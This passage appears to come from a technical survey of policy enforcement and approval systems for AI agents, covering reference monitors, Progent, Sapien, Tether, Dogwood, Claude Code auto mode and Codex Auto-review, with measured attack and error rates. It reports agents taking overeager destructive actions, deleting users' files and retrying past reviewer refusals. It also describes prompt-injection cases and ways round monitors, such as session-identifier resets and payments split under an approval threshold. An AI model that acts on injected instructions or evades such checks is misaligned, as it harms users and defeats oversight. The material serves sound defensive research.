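The requirements for such a component are much older than AI agents. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson set three conditions for what became known as a reference monitor: every access must pass through it, the programs it controls must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

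*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy system that can run as a proxy, protecting an existing agent without changes to its code. The proxy does not cover the agent's built-in tools, because calls to those tools never pass through it. Developers who can edit the agent's code can close this gap by adding the check inside the agent.

Fatmi tried to get around Faramesh 10,000 times in each of three ways: calling tools directly, going through a different software library and reusing old permits. None of the attempts succeeded. In normal operation, however, about 7 in 10,000 attempted actions ran without a valid permit, by Fatmi's measure of coverage. Fatmi attributes these to deliberately malformed requests and to faults that the test software introduced, but Anderson's condition has no exception for either.

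Designers keep the check outside the model to protect the check from tampering. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises them to treat the model as an untrusted actor.

Keeping the monitor small is the hardest condition to meet when an agent can run shell commands. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for such agents, with computer-checked proofs for its rule engine. But the monitor's guarantees also depend on the operating system's kernel, the software that traces commands, a layered file system, a network proxy and the code that interprets the traces. Nobody has proved all of these correct. Sistla and colleagues tested the interpretation code with randomly generated workflows, then had an agent attack the whole system. The attacks initially succeeded 40% of the time, but the rate fell to zero by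 the third version, after the team fixed gaps such as untracked hard links, which give one file a second name.

### Where the check can sit

An organisation can place a check in the harness, at a gateway in front of the tools, around the environment where programs run, or in the system that the action affects. The information available to the check depends on where it is placed.

| Place | Information available | Information missing |
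|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user's request, the conversation and all tool calls, including built-in tools | What a script does once it starts |
| Tool gateway | The details of each call and reply, for every connected agent | Built-in tools, and anything a program does without using the gateway |
| Sandbox and network | Files opened, programs started and connections made | The purpose of the work, and often the content of encrypted traffic |
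| Affected resource | The current state of the data, and requests arriving by any route | The agent's task, and what it read elsewhere |

Where a rule is checked affects what the check can detect. If an agent runs a script called `report.py`, a check in the harness can examine the command and perhaps the program's text. A sandbox, which confines a running program and limits what it can reach, can record that the program opened a customer file and then contacted an outside server. But that record doesn't show whether the user wanted the customers to receive the report.

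A check at the affected resource, by contrast, may not take the agent's task into account. GitHub would accept the assistant's broad token for any of the 50 repositories, although the summary concerns only repository A. But a limit at the resource works even if the agent finds a route that nobody anticipated. OpenAI therefore advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, such as enforcing spending thresholds in the payment system.

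A gateway and limits in the affected systems may be enough for an agent with a few well-defined business tools. A coding agent with a command line also needs a sandbox, because one permitted command can do almost anything.

### Rules on a single call

The simplest rules apply to one tool call at a time. A Progent rule names a tool, either allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "allow posting to Slack when the recipient is alice". Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. The agent then receives an explanation and can try something else.

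A model writes the starting policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

| What the agent has just learned | Proposed change to the policy | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants a summary of recent emails posted to Slack | Allow reading recent emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack | Widening |
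| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Allow Slack posts only to alice | Narrowing |
| A recent email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox | Allow sending email to the attacker, if the model falls for it | Widening |

Progent applies narrowings automatically, but a widening needs approval. To tell them apart, it compares the set of calls that each policy allows. If A(P) is the set allowed by the old policy and A(P′) the set allowed by the new one, the change is a narrowing when:

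A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The system tests this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. It finds none for the change to the Slack rule, because the old rule already allowed posts to everyone, including alice. It finds one for the injected change, which allows an email to the attacker. An update counts as a widening if it adds even one permission, even if it removes ten others. The model can still be fooled into proposing a bad rule, but the system won't classify that rule as a restriction if it adds a permission.

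Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted attacks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The solver did not affect these figures, because the system approved every widening of the policy to simulate a careless user. Most of the benefit came from the starting policy, which the model writes before the agent has read anything untrusted, and which alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the starting policy and each widening, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates were widenings.

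Rules that check each call separately work poorly when whether to allow a call depends on what the agent learns during the task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A policy that allows the agent to list transactions and send money would permit this refund, but it would also let the agent send any amount to anyone. The policy can't name the correct recipient in advance, because the agent has to read the transactions to find out who it is. Progent handles this by having a model rewrite the rules during the task. The alternative is a rule that refers to earlier calls.

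### Rules on what has already happened

"No external message after reading private data" is a rule of this kind. The enforcement point needs to store only one fact, whether the agent has read private data yet, so a two-state machine can represent the rule. The machine starts in the Clean state.

| State | Public read | Private read | External message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, stay Clean | Allow, move to Exposed | Allow, stay Clean |
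| Exposed | Allow, stay Exposed | Allow, stay Exposed | Refuse, stay Exposed |

Suppose the GitHub assistant can comment on issues and makes the following five calls. A comment in A counts as an external message because anyone can read it.

| Step | Call | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the issues in A | Clean | Allow | Clean |
| 2 | Post "Thanks, looking into this" in A | Clean | Allow | Clean |
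| 3 | Read code in a private repository | Clean | Allow | Exposed |
| 4 | Read the issues in A again | Exposed | Allow | Exposed |
| 5 | Post "Thanks, looking into this" in A | Exposed | Refuse | Exposed |

The calls in steps 2 and 5 are identical, so a rule that checks one call at a time would have to treat them alike. The refusal in step 5 is almost certainly a false alarm, since the comment contains nothing private. But the machine has no record of where the comment's text came from, and it would have refused a comment full of private code for the same reason.

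Sapien compiles its policies into larger machines that also store values. For the refund, the policy allows a payment only after the agent has listed the transactions, and only to a sender and for an amount on that list. A model writes a new policy for each task, using the user's request and the tools' documentation but no outside content.

*AutoCedar* (2026) describes Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, in which each rule permits or forbids an action by a given principal (a user or an agent) on a given resource, with optional conditions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports on Dogwood, an extension AWS released in August. A Dogwood rule can also require that something happened earlier, count how often it happened, or keep a running total. In AWS's documentation, one example rule lets an agent transfer money to an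 account only if it looked up that account's balance within the past hour. This rule would catch a mistyped account number. It would be less useful against an attacker who influences the agent, because the agent could look up the attacker's account first if the tool allowed it.

Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions can fail in ways that rules checking a single call can't. InfoQ describes a $5,000 limit on transfers and an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule counts only completed transfers, all three go through because none has completed when the requests arrive. If it counts requests, the system refuses the third because it brings the total to $6,000.

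The history also has to cover the right period. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, Dogwood rules in its managed service apply within one session and look back at most 24 hours. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new identifier starts an empty history. AWS warns about this for rate limits, but it applies equally to the rule about private data. If the agent's own software can choose a new identifier, it can return the machine to Clean while the private text is still in the model's context.

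Rules about history also provide less assurance, because Cedar's tools for analysing a set of policies mathematically do not work on them. According to InfoQ, AWS created a separate language for this reason.

### Labels that follow the data

Tether, published in November 2026, reduces false alarms by keeping a label on each file as well as one on the agent's context. In Sistla and colleagues' example, a company lets an agent upload a status report to GitHub but wants to keep its server inventory private. The agent runs three commands:

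1. It uploads the report. The report's label is "public", so Tether allows the upload.
2. It copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but changes the report's label to "sensitive".
3. It repeats the upload command from step 1, and Tether refuses.

The label would have followed the inventory through any number of intermediate copies. Meanwhile, the agent could still upload an unrelated public file, because copying the inventory did not bring its contents into the model's context. If the agent had read the inventory, its context would have taken on the stricter label:

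context label after reading = the stricter of (context label before, file's label)

Anything the agent wrote after that would have inherited at least that label. Sistla and colleagues argue that event-history rules such as Dogwood's must reconstruct this kind of flow from past calls and can do so only over a fixed number of steps.

To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. It then describes the results using a set of 11 basic actions, including read, copy and upload. If the policy permits every action the command performed, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the traffic; otherwise it discards both. When a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed from the first to the second, even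 if none did.

Sistla and colleagues also proved seven properties of their test policy in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One is that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can send secret data off the local machine. The proof covers the 11 basic actions, so it applies to real commands only if Tether translates them into those actions correctly.

Mandatory access control uses labels that neither users nor programs can override. Under the more familiar discretionary access control, a file's owner can share it with anyone. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply mandatory access control to groups of agents. Their system, SEAgent, labels each agent, tool and database, and records how information moves between them. Its policies then block certain paths or require the user to confirm them.

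In one scenario from Ji and colleagues, guests of a smart home can leave messages but only the owner may open the front door. A suitable policy would block any path from a guest's message to the door, including one through a second agent with more authority. No attack succeeded in their tests, which covered injection through tool results and databases as well as malicious agents. But Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to, so the tests provide no evidence about overeager actions.

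### What a monitor cannot enforce

Fred Schneider's paper *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that some policies are beyond any monitor of this type, however well someone builds it. Schneider considers a monitor that observes an execution one step at a time, knows only what has happened so far, and can do nothing except halt it. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation becomes final at some identifiable point. In symbols, where P(σ) means that the execution σ is acceptable and σ[..i] is its first i steps:

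if not P(σ), then for some i, every continuation of σ[..i] also violates P

Computer scientists call this a safety property, meaning roughly that some specified bad thing never happens. A monitor can enforce only properties of this kind because it must decide from the steps it has seen so far. If it halts an execution after i steps, it would also halt every other execution that begins with the same steps, including any that could still have turned out acceptable. If it instead waits until no acceptable ending is possible, and that point never comes, it never halts the execution.

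The rule about private data passes this test because once the agent has read private data and sent an external message, nothing it does later can undo the violation. Two other kinds of policy fail the test.

Refusing calls is not enough to enforce a policy that requires something to happen eventually. "The agent must tell the customer about the refund" is never finally broken, because the agent might still do it in the next step. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in Sapien, where an injection that persuades the agent to give up produces no forbidden call to block. AWS plans to let Dogwood express such requirements, but it will need another way to enforce them. A designer can sometimes turn the requirement into an ordering, such as "the agent may not close the case until it has told the customer". A monitor can enforce that by keeping the case open, although the agent may still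 never tell the customer.

Checking the other kind of rule requires comparing different executions. For example, a company might want private data to have no influence on what outsiders can observe, which is called non-interference. A single execution can't show whether this requirement holds, because that depends on whether the agent would have behaved the same way if the data had been different.

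Millstone and colleagues encountered this limit even though their gateway can do more than halt. In four trials, the agent worked out a protected value from other information and included it in its final answer, although the value had never entered its context. In another, an agent inferred information from the number of records that remained after filtering. The gateway had removed everything its rules required.

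### Measured results

Three systems from 2026 come with figures for both security and completed work.

| System | Test | Security | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 attack runs and 1,590 ordinary runs from two coding benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena | Blocked all 344 attacks | Blocked something in 4.7% of ordinary runs |
| Millstone and colleagues' gateway | 3,621 trials with four models on mock versions of two business services, Jira and ServiceNow | Leaks and forbidden changes fell from 57.6% to 0.2% of trials | Fulfilled requests fell from 79.1% to 60.9% |
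| Sapien | AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks | Ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon | Within a few percent of an unrestricted agent |

Tether's perfect score applies only to runs in which it can trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes or database queries, though they report that Tether can block many of those outright. They also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so the false-alarm rate may be higher on unfamiliar work. On the same runs, Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer, caught 91.6% of attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of ordinary runs.

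Some of Tether's false alarms look more like correct detections. In 50 of the 74 cases, the agent had tried to edit a protected file when the task didn't call for it. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through every folder, which opens secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents.

Agents fulfilled far fewer requests with the gateway, but without it they often leaked protected data while doing the work. When Millstone and colleagues counted only requests fulfilled without a leak or forbidden change, the gateway raised the rate by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2) compared with agents restrained only by instructions. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the design.

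Sapien's figures come from a stricter test than Progent's. Shi and colleagues counted the attacks that succeeded against a working agent using Progent, while Tiffany and colleagues assumed the attacker already had complete control of the agent and checked whether Sapien's policy left any route to the attacker's goal. On Toolathlon, Sapien ruled out about twice as many attacks as a plain list of allowed tools, but between 15% and 38% of attacks remained possible.

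Checking simple rules is unlikely to slow an agent much. With 256 policies on an ordinary workstation, Faramesh took 2.24 milliseconds to reach a typical decision and 9.61 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. A model usually takes far longer to write the call being checked. Checks that depend on earlier actions can slow down as the log grows. Sistla and colleagues report that tracing every command noticeably slowed their experiments, but they give no figure.

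### Whether an allowed action serves the task

Fixed rules cannot establish whether a permitted action is a good idea. The invoice agent's subscription renewal, for instance, would pass any check on vendor and amount. Shi and colleagues put such cases outside Progent's scope, giving the example of an attacker who gets a shopping agent to prefer one of several valid products. Tether cannot stop an agent from writing malicious code into a file the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena need a person or model to judge the content.

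Defenders of fixed rules reply that a limit caps the harm an agent can do, whatever its reason for acting. Fatmi deliberately leaves intent out of Faramesh, arguing that judging it would make decisions unpredictable and impossible to reproduce.

Fixed rules are enough only if the organisation could tolerate the worst outcome they allow. Suppose an agent may pay approved vendors up to $5,000 at a time. If it pays the wrong invoice 100 times, it can lose $500,000 without breaking a rule. A limit on total spending would cap the loss, but only if the policy's author thinks to include one. For an agent that drafts code for others to review, the worst permitted outcome is a bad draft, so fixed rules may be enough. For an agent that sends legal notices, a single permitted message could do serious damage, and limits on recipients or frequency would not prevent errors in its content.

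Sapien tries to narrow this gap by letting rules include a yes-or-no question for a separate model to answer, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The question concerns only the values at issue, which leaves less room for manipulation than an open-ended judgement about the whole task. But the answer still depends on a model's judgement, and Tiffany and colleagues describe this part of the system as best effort.

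## Approval by people and by automated reviewers

When fixed rules cannot determine whether a call serves the user's task, the policy can send the call to a reviewer. Until recently, the reviewer was nearly always a person. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began offering a second AI model as the reviewer in their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

### How an approval prompt works

Suppose the GitHub assistant tries to run a script while fixing the build. The enforcement point holds the call, and the harness shows it to the user, who can usually allow it once, allow it and similar calls from now on, or refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that if the user refuses, the agent looks for another way to finish the task. Allowing all similar calls in effect changes the policy mid-task, because the enforcement point will no longer hold them for approval.

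The user can judge only what the approval prompt displays. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A more useful prompt would list the files the command will change and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, show whether the user can recover them.

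*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an interface that also links the proposed action to relevant earlier ones and shows their combined effect. For the GitHub assistant, the prompt might read: "Post this comment publicly. Earlier in this session, the agent read private code."

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval.

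A high approval rate doesn't prove users are careless. If 97% of the proposed commands were fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. Still, the gap suggests users will reject a request when there is something in it to think about.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt said too little to support a decision (some reports involved both). The paper attributes the use of automatic approval to fatigue, because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly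 deleted some users' files, most commonly when they ran it with full access and without a sandbox or an automated reviewer.

Some users may simply have changed how they supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* says that repeated approvals may reflect pressure to deliver and warns vendors not to treat them as consent to the same action in the future.

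### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring.

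Claude Code's auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. Adding the testers as a second check behind auto mode would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, because they caught six of the 116 commands it missed.

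Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed about the same. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' low block rate, since they approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

One likely reason is that they had little to lose, since they were not working on their own code or on real projects. A developer guarding a live customer database might read more carefully. The vendor ran the study for Anthropic, which sells the product that performed better. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about ambiguous ones. Finally, it counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

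Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Harm that was on the scale of deleting rows from a production database and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

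These sessions involved real work, but users chose which mode to use. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions contain more opportunities for serious harm, and some of the difference between the modes comes from the work users do in them.

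### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers:

1. **Harmless tools and the user's own rules.** Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these calls run at once. So do calls that the user has specifically allowed, although auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any code run.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
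3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new sub-agents and file operations outside the project go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the call.

When the GitHub assistant fixes a build, reading the code falls into the first tier, editing it into the second, and pushing the change to GitHub into the third. The classifier would normally allow a push to the session's own working branch, which is a listed exception, but block a push straight to the main branch, which bypasses review.

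The classifier has more than twenty default block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and affecting other people's work. It checks an action against these rules, then against the exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. It evaluates the real effect of a call, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. Organisations can edit the rules and list the systems they trust. Since August, users have been unable to approve some actions in auto mode, such as sending secrets outside. To take such an action, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

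The classifier decides in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the call, it processes the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and removes almost everything else. It leaves out the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user agreed earlier. It leaves out tool results because that is where hostile instructions usually arrive. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user did not ask the agent to send passwords.

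The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent could have found the name through a proper search or made it up. When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

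Sub-agents need extra checks because a sub-agent receives the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user, which makes any task look authorised. The classifier therefore checks each task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's actual request. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions at the end, but by then it can only attach a warning to the results.

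When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the run instead.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November.

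### How often auto mode is wrong

In March Anthropic published error rates for each stage. The ordinary calls came from its own employees.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would wrongly block about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls. The second stage releases roughly 810 of those and leaves 40 blocked. It also releases some dangerous calls, which raises the miss rates.

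Forty in 10,000 is a small number, but a session contains many calls. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a run of 25 calls would be:

1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 9.5%

Sistla and colleagues found that auto mode wrongly blocked 9.7% of ordinary runs. Gusto found a block in a similar share of its session transcripts, roughly 10%, though some of those blocks were presumably correct. A wrongful block usually requires one retry, so most users can probably tolerate this rate.

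The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it amounts to about nine cases out of 52. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The classifier missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30% for its miss rate. This interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic collected the cases from actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since March. After it hardened auto mode against attacks from Apollo Research, a UK safety company, the miss rate on those attacks was 7%.

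### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. In one example, the user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent prepares a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but accepts the request as permission, although the user never mentioned rewriting history. It can also treat approval of one action as approval of the next similar one.

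The classifier's instructions are meant to prevent this by treating anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. Anthropic tried to reduce the errors further by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The problem also occurs outside Claude Code. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

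People face the same difficulty, but a person who gave the instruction at least knows what they meant by it. A classifier has to infer the meaning from a few words. Users can make this easier by naming the action and its target. For example, "force-push my branch" leaves much less to infer than "clean up".

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex runs in a sandbox where the agent can read files, edit files in its working folders and run local commands. An action outside the sandbox normally needs the user's approval. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent decides whether to approve the action instead.

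*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for all 720.

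Auto-review differs from auto mode mainly in what the reviewer receives, according to the documentation page OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Calls reviewed | Everything outside the first two tiers | Requests to leave the sandbox, and some tool calls that need approval |
| Information supplied | User's messages and tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and tool results |
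| Further checks | None described | Read-only checks, used rarely |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| What happens at the limit | Manual approval | Codex interrupts the turn |

OpenAI's reviewer can check whether the name of job "abc123" came from a search, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. The published figures don't show which choice is better. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, while auto mode caught 83% of real ones. But the two companies used different cases, and Anthropic's sample was small enough that auto mode's true rate could be as high as OpenAI's figure.

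Auto-review also caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections designed to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

In a test for wrongful refusals, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests people would allow. It is weaker evidence that the approvals were right, because tired employees may have approved some bad requests, and the test would count Auto-review as correct for approving them too.

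A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. The request goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that type of decision. This avoids vague consent, since the user selects a specific action already on the screen.

### Comparative tests

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products using prompt injections. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each on the versions available on 17 July 2026. OpenAI later published results for its own models on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, using a different benchmark, which counts harmful outcomes when an agent operates a computer.

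| Test | Agent | Without automated review | With automated review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs: successful injections | Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Trajectory Labs: successful injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| OpenAI: harmful outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| OpenAI: harmful outcomes | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Anthropic reported that none of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection it added. Also, if repeats of a scenario tend to have the same outcome, the effective sample size is closer to 72 than 720, and the true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as about 4%.

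GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse in this test, with or without review. The difference between its two scores can't all be due to the reviewer, because the unreviewed mode also removed the sandbox. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, without the safeguards in each company's browser tools. It had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so they were new to every model in the comparison.

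The comparison is now out of date. When Anthropic published the results in August, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before. Trajectory Labs tested Codex 0.144.5, and Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.170.0 on 18 November.

OpenAI's September results suggest that a reviewer helps most when the agent is more prone to causing harm. Auto-review cut harmful outcomes by about four-fifths for GPT-5.6 Sol but by only a quarter for GPT-6 Astra, which rarely caused harm even without it. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

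### Whether one model should guard another

The main objection to automated review is that the reviewer shares the agent's weaknesses. Both are language models, so the same misleading text may fool both. Willison accepts that automated review is better than asking people to approve every step, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He also wants more independent confirmation of the injection results, and doubts that any reviewer could recognise a malicious software package when installing it looks like a normal part of the job. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

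OpenAI concedes much of this. Its testers found cases where Auto-review could be misled, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this type of system ever to give firm guarantees. They also say Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks. Detecting such deception requires other methods, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

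An agent can also try again after a refusal. If a reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts got through would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Real attempts are not independent, because a reviewer will often reject a reworded command for the same reason as the original. But retries still raise the risk, which is why both products limit how many times an agent can be refused.

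OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that began just after Auto-review had refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by repeating a similar command. It exploited a deliberately poor configuration in 0.3% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did neither.

Defenders of automated review reply that the realistic alternatives, a person who has stopped reading the prompts or no review at all, are worse. They also argue that a separate model is better placed than the agent to judge an action. Training rewards the agent for finishing the task, so it may treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. Anthropic strengthens this separation by withholding the agent's messages from the reviewer.

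The reply is convincing for routine work, where there are too many actions for anyone to check carefully. It is much weaker for the few actions that could cause serious, permanent damage. Missing one dangerous action in ten may be acceptable if the usual result is a broken test environment, but not if it is a deleted customer database. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who does check every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

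### What to leave for people to approve

Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. Vorwerck describes the Gusto engineer who checks production changes by hand and an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who personally reviews comments on colleagues' code before the agent posts them. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Codex now supports a similar arrangement through rules that require fresh human approval for particular commands.

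*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt they answered. Reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. The ranking of approval policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue, so the simulation cannot be used to determine how many prompts are too many.

Asking people to approve a plan is one way to get them to pay closer attention, as the 39% rejection rate suggests. However, an approved plan limits the agent only if the enforcement point checks each action against it.

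The agent can also be told when to stop and ask for approval. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy for actions such as purchases and certain messages. In simulated workplaces, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The policy is only an instruction, so it can't replace a boundary.

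Even a careful approver can't stop an action that never triggers an approval request. In one scenario in *Approve What, Exactly?*, the policy required approval for large payments, and an attack that split a payment into smaller ones succeeded every time. When the policy also limited the total, the attack never succeeded.

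## Granting and withdrawing authority during a task

A limit that fits a task at the start is often wrong by the middle. It may be too narrow, as when the GitHub assistant's build fix turns out to need a change to a shared library in another repository. It can also become too wide. Once the assistant has pushed its fix, it no longer needs write access, but a hidden instruction in the next issue it reads could still cause it to misuse that access. Sometimes the work stays the same but its authorisation changes, because the user revises the request or a manager withdraws an approval.

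### Task tokens and leases

The sequence starts with the task token that OpenAI recommends, which records who asked for the work and for what purpose. For the build fix, it might run as follows:

1. The user asks for the fix, and the system creates a task token that covers repository A.
2. The harness exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that can only read A's code.
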